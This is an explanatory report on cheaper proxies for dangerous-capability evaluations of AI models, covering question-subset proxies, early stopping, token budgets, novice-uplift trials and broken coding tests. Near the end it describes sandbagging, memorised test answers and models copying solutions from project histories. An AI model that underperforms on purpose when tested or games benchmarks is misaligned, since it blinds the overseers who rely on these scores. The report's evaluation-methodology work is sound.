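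SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing in code and involves no images, yet 63 of the 100 questions selected to predict it come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between the models. But the visual questions predict coding ability only as long as models that are good at visual tasks are also good at coding. If a company trained its next model on much more code but no more of anything else, the model might fix more bugs without solving any more puzzles, and the proxy would not show the improvement.

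### Stopping runs early

A developer can also keep every task and shorten the runs. EarlyEval, a system from Shi and colleagues, tries to recognise when an agent has already solved a task and when it has no real chance of doing so. They describe an agent that fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing it. Other runs are clearly hopeless long before they end, such as when an agent keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error.

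EarlyEval is trained on more than 21,000 finished runs with known outcomes. It describes the state of each run after every step with several hundred numbers, which record things like how many files the agent had edited, how long ago it last hit an error, and which words appeared in its commands. If the benchmark has published solutions, EarlyEval also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with them.

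Shi and colleagues use these descriptions to train two classifiers, each made of many small decision trees. One estimates the probability that a run will succeed, and the other the probability that it will fail. They then adjust the probabilities using runs held out of training, so that predictions given a 95% probability should be right about 95% of the time. During a new run, EarlyEval checks both probabilities after every step. If either reaches a preset threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the result.

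Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on agents that were absent from the training data:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
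| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |

Input tokens fall more than steps do because the last steps of a run resend the longest history. A new scaffold is harder for EarlyEval to handle than a new model because it changes the pattern of steps in a run. With the threshold at 0.90, EarlyEval saved only 7% of steps on Terminal-Bench when the scaffold was new.

The failure classifier was right in 89% to 97% of the runs it stopped, at the stricter setting for SWE-bench Verified and the settings shown for the other benchmarks. The success classifier was right 94% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but only 69% of the time on Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, and it never stopped a run on Toolathlon. Shi and colleagues therefore used the failure classifier alone to rank agents on Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon. The rankings closely matched those from full runs, with rank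 correlations of 0.96 or higher.

But with only a failure classifier, the only possible mistake is to stop a run that would have succeeded, so every mistake lowers an agent's score. The best agents lost the most. On Terminal-Bench with a new model, the average loss was 2.0 points across all 37 agents and 3.1 points for the top three. This is partly because strong agents have more successes to lose. They may also recover from situations in which the weaker agents in the training data failed. Underestimating the strongest agents is the worst kind of error in a test for dangerous capabilities.

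Shi and colleagues intend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and recommend full runs for final scores. EarlyEval also needs many finished runs on the same benchmark, which a new or private test of dangerous capabilities is unlikely to have.

### Why the reported savings differ so much

The Hugging Face article reports that evaluators can shrink static benchmarks, whose questions need no agent, by a factor of 100 to 200 without losing the ranking, but can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of at most 2 to 3.5. Song and colleagues claim to match the accuracy of a random sample of agent tasks at about 1/100 of the cost. All three figures can be right because they describe different kinds of saving.

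Static benchmarks can be cut by large factors because they start out large. Precision depends mainly on how many items are left, and a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points whether the full benchmark has 500 questions or 14,000. Cutting MMLU by a factor of 140 leaves 100 questions, while the same cut to a 50-task agent benchmark leaves less than one task. Even Ndzomga's 21 tasks would have a standard error of up to 11 points if they were a random sample.

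PACE saves money mainly because each item is cheaper. For SWE-bench Verified, it replaces 500 tasks with 100 questions, which is only a fivefold reduction. But each task costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the questions cost between 1 and 5 cents each on average, so the total falls from $595 to between $1 and $4.50. By a rough calculation, matching PACE's average error with a random sample would take about 190 tasks, or $226, for a model that solves 70% of the tasks. PACE would then be about 50 to 250 times cheaper, which is consistent with the claim.

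That comparison leaves out the cost of building the proxy. At the same prices, running all the candidate questions costs about $890 per model, or $12,500 for 14 models. Song and colleagues took the agent scores from a public leaderboard, but a company with a private test would also have to pay to get its own. PACE's average error falls from 3.8 points with 100 questions to 3.3 with 400, then rises slightly with 500, whereas a random sample of the real tasks keeps getting more accurate as the tester adds tasks.

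Combining methods doesn't close the gap for tests that still run the agent. If a developer ran 21 of 50 tasks and early stopping saved a third of the tokens, the cost would fall by a factor of about 3.5. The real saving would probably be smaller, since outcomes are likely to be hardest to predict for tasks of middling difficulty.

### Ranking models and checking them against a threshold

A proxy that ranks systems very well can still be useless for estimating their absolute scores. A ranking is enough to choose between two scaffolds or to see whether a change in training helped, but deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold usually requires an absolute score.

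Suppose five agents in a new scaffold would score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on the full benchmark, and a proxy fitted to an older scaffold predicts 15 points too low for each. The proxy ranks the agents perfectly, but if the indicative threshold is 50%, it fails to flag the two that reach it, because its highest prediction is 45%.

Errors that differ from model to model also matter more near a threshold. PACE's average error of 3.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.8 points if the errors follow a bell curve. The proxy would then score a model below the threshold about a third of the time when its true score is 2 points above it, but would put two models 12 points apart in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. To catch 95% of models exactly at the threshold, the developer would need to act on any prediction above a cutoff set about 8 points below the threshold.

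The 30–70% filter also discards the tasks that reveal most about whether a model has reached a threshold well above what past models can do. The difficulty of these tasks is close to the threshold, so nearly all past models will have failed them. Discarding them is sensible for ranking. Ndzomga found that keeping only the hardest tasks gave a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the middle range, because tasks that all agents fail don't distinguish between them. A developer watching for a threshold should still keep some of the hard tasks, because a model's first few successes on them may justify a full assessment even if its overall score has hardly moved.

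Rankings can still help if one of the models has been through the full assessment. Suppose last month's checkpoint was clearly below the threshold. A new checkpoint that ranks below it on the proxy, in the same scaffold, probably doesn't need a full assessment. If the new checkpoint ranks higher, the old result no longer justifies skipping the assessment, and the ranking doesn't show how much closer to the threshold the new checkpoint is.

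### When the next model is different

Testing a proxy by leaving out one model at a time can overstate how reliable it will be on the next release. For example, PACE's 14 models include both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so when Song and colleagues left out one, they still fitted the proxy to data from the other. A new model may have no close predecessor in the data, and it may be stronger than every model there.

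Song and colleagues acknowledge that PACE's error may grow when a new model's architecture or kind of training is very different from those of the models in the data, and they advise updating the data regularly. Maia Polo and colleagues give a similar warning about choosing questions based on which past models answered them correctly, because those patterns can shift over time and may not hold for a model that specialises in one field.

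A proxy's accuracy also depends on how many past models it is built from. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects questions that strongly predict the total score but overlap little with one another. Given results from 30 or 50 past models, this method generally predicted scores better than earlier methods, but it performed poorly with very few.

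Plain random sampling is safer for an unusual model because it doesn't assume that the new model resembles the old ones. Its error depends on the number of tasks and the model's own success rate, so the tester can still estimate the error. A fitted proxy relies on patterns from past models, such as the link between solving visual puzzles and fixing bugs, and data on those models can't show whether the patterns hold for the new one.

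Capability thresholds make this worse because they often mark something no past model has done. If every model in the data is below the threshold, the developer can count the proxy's false alarms but cannot measure how often it misses a model that has crossed, so any estimate of its sensitivity is an extrapolation.

Running a small part of the real test on each new model helps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports predictions for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. The predictions used only data from earlier models and a few of each new model's own benchmark scores. Those few scores helped more than adding data from more old models. A developer could apply the same idea by running 30 randomly chosen agent tasks alongside the proxy, which would cost about $36 on SWE-bench Verified at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices. The sample's standard error would be up to 9 points,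 too large to reveal a 5-point error in the proxy. But if the sample and the proxy differed by 20 points or more, the developer would have good reason to distrust the proxy for that model and run the full benchmark.

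## Estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs

An agent can fail a task it could do because it runs out of tokens. Running every task in a benchmark doesn't fix this if every run has the same low token cap, and a proxy fitted to those runs will also give estimates that are too low. Evaluators therefore want to know how much higher the score would be with a larger token budget, preferably without running every task at that budget.

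### Scores as curves

For a pass/fail task, let κ be the number of tokens an agent has used when it first succeeds. The score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = share of runs with κ ≤ t

which can stay level or rise as t grows, but never falls. A score at a fixed cap is one point on this capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens. Most readers can't tell where on the curve a published score lies, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gave no token limit.

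The bound can be very loose. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent capped at 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 attempts at construction tasks, having used up its tokens before writing anything. On two of the tasks, doubling the cap raised its passes from 1 in 8 attempts to 4 in 4. The instructions still stated the old limit, so the earlier failures were caused by the cap itself rather than by the agent reading about it.

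A tester doesn't need separate runs for each budget. If the agent runs with a cap of 50 million tokens and the software logs when each run succeeds, the tester can read off the score at any lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this because everything except the budget stays the same. Comparing token use across models can mislead. On a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. An agent might work faster if it knew its budget was small, so reading scores off a larger run may slightly underestimate performance at low budgets.

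### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen and colleagues measured these curves at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in half of them it learned whether its answers were right. It could submit many answers per attempt, and the best one counted. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the older parts. The average gains over the usual budgets were:

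| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

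The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a token budget 600 times the usual one barely improved performance. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and the HealthBench agents had no tools. But the models had not reached their limit, because dividing the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counting the best raised the share of answers above the study's pass mark from 50% to 78%. A flat curve therefore shows only that one way of using tokens has stopped helping.

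The study also drew on AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 71 narrow tasks such as breaking into a practice website. All ten models tested on these were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, so five attempts at all 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

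AISI says newer models benefit more from extra tokens, but this is true only of some kinds of work. On the cyber tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, it was between −0.07 and 0.20.

### How the cap changes a time horizon

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. To estimate it, evaluators run the agent on tasks with known human times and fit the curve

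P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(log₂h − log₂T)))

where P is the chance of success, T is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and a sets how quickly success falls with length. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out, this is a form of item response theory, with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

AISI reports 80% horizons, which are shorter than 50% horizons because they require more reliability. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so if the odds halve each time the task length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

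Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised AISI's estimate of the frontier 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The increase is convincing, but the 14-hour figure is unreliable. It is probably longer than any task tested, since the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 took a person 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. That month, AISI also thought success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a reliable horizon, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The later 14-hour estimate comes from a penalised fit, a method that gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task, though the answer then depends partly on the penalty.

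The cap also affects the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months, so they would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. That difference would matter to anyone using growth rates to schedule tests.

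Longer tasks need more tokens, which is why the cap matters so much. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 289 software and cyber tasks and found that the tokens needed roughly follow a power law:

tokens = c × Tᵇ

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens. A ten-hour task then needs 5 to 10 million, and a cap of 2.5 million rules out every task longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, however capable the agent is. Shorter tasks are unaffected. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

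The law is too rough to be used alone to set a budget. AISI's illustration (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's) implies an exponent of at least 1.7, well outside the fitted range. The fit may also understate how quickly token needs grow, because tasks that require more tokens than the cap allows never appear among the successes.

### Two models that tie at a low budget

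In an invented suite of 100 tasks, 40 take a person 15 minutes, 30 take two hours and 30 take ten hours. They need 0.5 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens respectively. Given enough tokens, model A can do 36 of the shortest tasks, 6 of the two-hour tasks and none of the longest. Model B can do 36, 24 and 15.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 36% |
| 2.5 million | 36% | 36% |
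| 5 million | 42% | 60% |
| 50 million | 42% | 75% |

A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would report a tie. Both curves would also look flat between 1 million and 2.5 million tokens, but only because the suite has no tasks that take humans between 15 minutes and two hours. The tester could spot this problem from the human times, which show that 60 of the 64 tasks each model failed are too long for the budget.

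Running both models on every task with a cap of 50 million tokens would use about 4.6 billion tokens, 90% of them on failed runs. The tester could instead cap every run at 2.5 million tokens, then continue a random 16 of each model's 64 unfinished runs to 50 million. This would use about 1.4 billion tokens. If a share f of a model's continued runs succeed, its estimated score is (36 + 64f)%. The estimates average 42% for model A and 75% for model B, with standard errors of about 4 and 7 points. This is precise enough to detect the 33-point gap between the models, but not a 5-point gap.

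### Spending large budgets selectively

Before paying for longer runs, a tester can check how many failures came from running out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that, when models received feedback, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ran out of tokens, compared with 13.2% of Terminal-Bench runs. The other failed runs ended when the agent kept submitting the same answer. With the same setup, a higher token cap could therefore add at most 0.3 points to the average SWE-Bench Pro score and 13.2 points to the Terminal-Bench score.

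The real gain may be well below that maximum. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes repeating all 21 runs that had hit a 5-million-token cap, this time without the cap. Only some of the agents improved substantially. Another agent in the study submitted a partial answer with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a higher cap would not have helped it.

It is easier to predict which tasks would benefit from more tokens than to predict which runs would. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models to forecast the progress of AI research agents from the early part of their runs. For a single run, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the score would not change. But when the models read all the runs on a task together, their ranking of tasks by remaining improvement had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. This method may work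 less well for pass/fail tasks, where the score does not change until the agent succeeds.

AISI is also trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking when a model's reach stops rising with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. They count a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points per doubling. With 500 runs, that threshold allows one success during the last doubling. With the 60 runs behind each FrontierMath curve, it allows none, but seeing no such successes in 60 independent runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

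A budget large enough for one model may be too small for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually plateaus for models from every release period it examines. A sufficient budget therefore probably exists, but evaluators have to find it again for each generation.

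AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This helps estimate what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model can do. In the invented example, model B's cost per success is lowest at 0.5 million tokens, where the model scores 36%, less than half its score at 50 million.

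Evaluators can also run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops repeating runs once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. It cut 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which have short questions. A tester who can afford only five long runs per task has fewer runs to cut. The tool's technical paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), warns that its uncertainty ranges can be too narrow when samples are small or success rates are close to 0% or 100%, which is common on hard agent tasks. As a precaution, optstop requires more data when estimated success falls below 1%.

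### Extrapolating the curve

Some budgets are too large to test even on a sample. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, which suggests estimating scores at larger budgets by extending a straight line on a logarithmic budget scale. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 46% at 10 million, extending the line gives about 60% at 50 million. With 500 independent runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.7 points, so the 95% range is roughly 53% to 67%.

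That range assumes the line stays straight. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that the gains eventually shrank, so a straight line would overestimate scores at the largest budgets.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, AISI's second technical paper on the subject, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, helps explain when the line might bend. It finds that successful runs on the same task need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a log scale. The chance of solving a given task therefore stays low, rises steeply around some budget and then levels off. A benchmark's overall curve looks smooth when these steep rises happen at many different budgets across its tasks. By this account, the curve keeps rising only while there are solvable tasks left that need more tokens. Evaluators can't tell from low-budget runs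 how many such tasks remain, because an agent fails both the tasks that need slightly more tokens than the cap and the tasks it could never solve.

Statistical methods for censored data can use the runs that stopped at the cap, which show only that success would have taken more tokens. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to put upper bounds on the effort a task will need while continuing only some runs to completion. Estimating high-budget performance from a time-horizon curve is less reliable. Success falls with task length more slowly than it would if an agent had a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. This might be because agents become less likely to fail as they progress, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same pattern can arise when the risk is constant within each task and some tasks are riskier than others. Only repeated runs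 of the same tasks can separate the two explanations.

A tester can measure an extrapolation's error on an older model that has already run at the high budget. The tester fits the line to that model's low-budget results and compares the prediction with its actual high-budget score. The error may be larger for a new model. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given much more computing per task than they ever used in training. If so, an older model's plateau is weak evidence of where a newer one's will be, and the tester still needs some full-length runs of the new model on the hardest tasks.

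## Checking whether a proxy predicts the real outcome

PACE predicts a model's score on SWE-bench Verified to within about 2 points, which is useful only if that score reflects how well the model fixes real software. A developer who relies on a proxy therefore needs to check both that it predicts the full assessment and that the full assessment predicts the real outcome. A weak correlation at either step makes the proxy a worse predictor of the outcome. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the full assessment, and the assessment has a correlation of 0.8 with the real outcome. If the proxy carries no other information about the outcome, its correlation with the outcome is only 0.64.

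To check a proxy against a full assessment, a developer needs results on both from several models. The link to the real outcome is harder to check. Evaluators can't run an experiment whose outcome is a biological attack, for example, so they look for a test closer to that outcome, such as a laboratory trial with beginners.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

Models did very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge before anyone had run a large trial. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix difficult virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even on questions in their own specialities. LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, includes a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate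 AI model safety might be about to break* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on that test in September 2024, two months after LAB-Bench's release, compared with about 79% for experts who could use the internet.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models help beginners answer such questions. They gave problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks to people with little biology experience, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the study was small, and only ten people did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models.

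*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a randomised laboratory trial with 153 beginners, run between June and August 2025. Righetti, a senior author, had called for a trial of this kind in 2024. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and no technical instruction. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

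The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

### Why the trial shows neither safety nor danger

The comparison is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

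Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the rates they actually saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

To get more from the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. Access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the shared upper limit is a coincidence). If a developer's capability threshold were a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, this result wouldn't show whether the models had crossed it, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The result does make a tripling unlikely, at least for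 those models, those users and that kind of task.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, the model group succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The most useful finding for a future trial is probably that, when few people finish, measuring how far each person got provides much more information than counting finishers.

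But even a clear benefit would not have shown that the models could enable an attack. The laboratory was already stocked, participants did the steps as separate tasks, and the DNA assembly was easier than in real projects.

### Why the question tests looked so much better

A written test usually supplies a well-posed question. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models working alone on the computer-based tasks often beat beginners working with models. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

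The YouTube ratings suggest that the main obstacle was hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. If so, better models would not change the result much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, gives reason to doubt this. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right fragments from a set. This step is purely computational, so it doesn't depend on hands-on skill.

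In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 completed the task. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right fragments and a suitable method. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), so the hands-on work was less of a bottleneck than it had first appeared. The 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

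Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 made several serious mistakes in their advice that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. The trial's result is therefore already out of date, and a new trial could find a larger effect, which is the direction that matters for safety. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

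New trials come slowly because they take so much work. The participants attended for about 22,600 hours in total, and METR (2026) says that setting up the trial took four people more than a year. METR sees a shortage of people who can run such trials, not their cost, as the main barrier. Because one trial with one generation of models provides a single data point, it would take years at that pace to collect enough trials to calculate how well any question test predicts their results.

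The closest later trial is in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them had AI tools while they worked on challenges such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Because hacking takes place on a computer, benchmark tasks probably resemble trial tasks more closely than they do in biology.

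Developers can also build proxies that resemble laboratory work more closely. For *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, hid what the laboratory had decided, and asked agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria, in one run per task. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. An expert user could supply such a hint, but a beginner usually couldn't, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test with 100 tasks on raw experimental data. Both tests measure agents working alone, so they don't measure how much an agent would help a beginner.

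A developer could update the trial more cheaply by giving each new model the questions that participants asked and having experts mark its advice. This would cost little more than the tokens and the marking time, and the test would include the vague questions that beginners ask. But the developer couldn't tell from it how a conversation would have continued after better advice, or whether the participant would have followed that advice correctly.

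### Coding tests that accept bad work and reject good work

Coding is a useful second case because experts can review a finished patch much faster than a beginner can learn laboratory work. SWE-bench Verified marks each patch by running the project's own tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68% to allow for disagreement between reviewers.

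After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Scores based on the maintainers' standard averaged 24 points lower than the automated scores. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a limit on their ability. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

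How much the gap matters depends on what the benchmark is used to decide. A company that wants to merge a model's code should count every rejection. A developer using the benchmark as a proxy for dangerous hacking ability should mostly ignore rejections for poor style, since an attacker's code only has to work. The benchmark can therefore overstate a model's usefulness and still be a fair measure of its danger.

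The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of these difficult tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

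METR's study seems to contradict this, but both results can be right. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A flawed test causes this kind of error only when a model writes a correct patch, and METR's patches came from models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often wrote patches that were actually wrong. OpenAI, meanwhile, deliberately looked where flaws were likely. Together, the results suggest that the tests reject more good work as models improve. If so, an error rate measured on old models will be too low for new ones.

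OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

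The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. On others, models may have guessed or known what the tests checked for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

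These faults carry over to any proxy fitted to the benchmarks. PACE and EarlyEval both aim to reproduce SWE-bench Verified results, so the more accurate they are, the more closely they reproduce its mistakes. Broken tasks may also partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues found only a tiny gain from larger token budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, since a larger budget can't fix a broken task.

### How a good proxy goes bad

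A proxy that once predicted well can stop doing so as models change, even if nobody changes the test.

The simplest case is saturation, when models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them and a high score no longer predicts much about the expensive test. The real maximum may be well below 100%, as the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified show, so a plateau at 81% can look like slow progress in the models when it is the limit of the test. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies had implicitly used low scores to argue that their models were safe. Once a test saturates, developers can no longer make that argument and have to show that their safeguards work or pay for a harder test.

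Training on the test makes scores too high. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a detail that the task description left out. The model's written reasoning mentioned that detail, which appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a task.

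Inflated scores in a safety test lead to false alarms, but they can also cause misses if developers use contaminated scores to set an indicative threshold. Suppose earlier models with a worrying level of real ability scored 80%, and 15 of those points came from memory. A developer might set the indicative threshold at 75%. A new model with the same ability that had never seen the tasks would score 65% and fall below the threshold. OpenAI advises keeping published tasks behind passwords and filtering them out of training data, and it now prefers tasks that experts write privately. Private tasks cost more, which reduces the saving from using a proxy.

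Sandbagging makes scores too low, so it is the most dangerous of the three for a test meant to catch dangerous models. It requires some degree of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the error is in the same direction every time. Comparing the proxy with the full assessment may not help either, because the model can underperform on both.

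### What fine-tuning and better tools can rule out

Weak elicitation also makes scores too low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software vulnerabilities of one type. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. They conclude that tests can prove a model has an ability but cannot put an upper limit on what it can do, because more training or better tools might reveal further abilities.

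Fine-tuning helps with both poor elicitation and sandbagging. A tester trains the model on correct solutions to some tasks and then tests it on others of the same kind. If the score remains low after thorough training, the model probably can't do those tasks, or at least not for anyone with similar data, tools and skill. If the score rises sharply, the model may already have had the ability, or the training may have taught it. When assessing misuse risk, the difference often doesn't matter, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model would get the same result.

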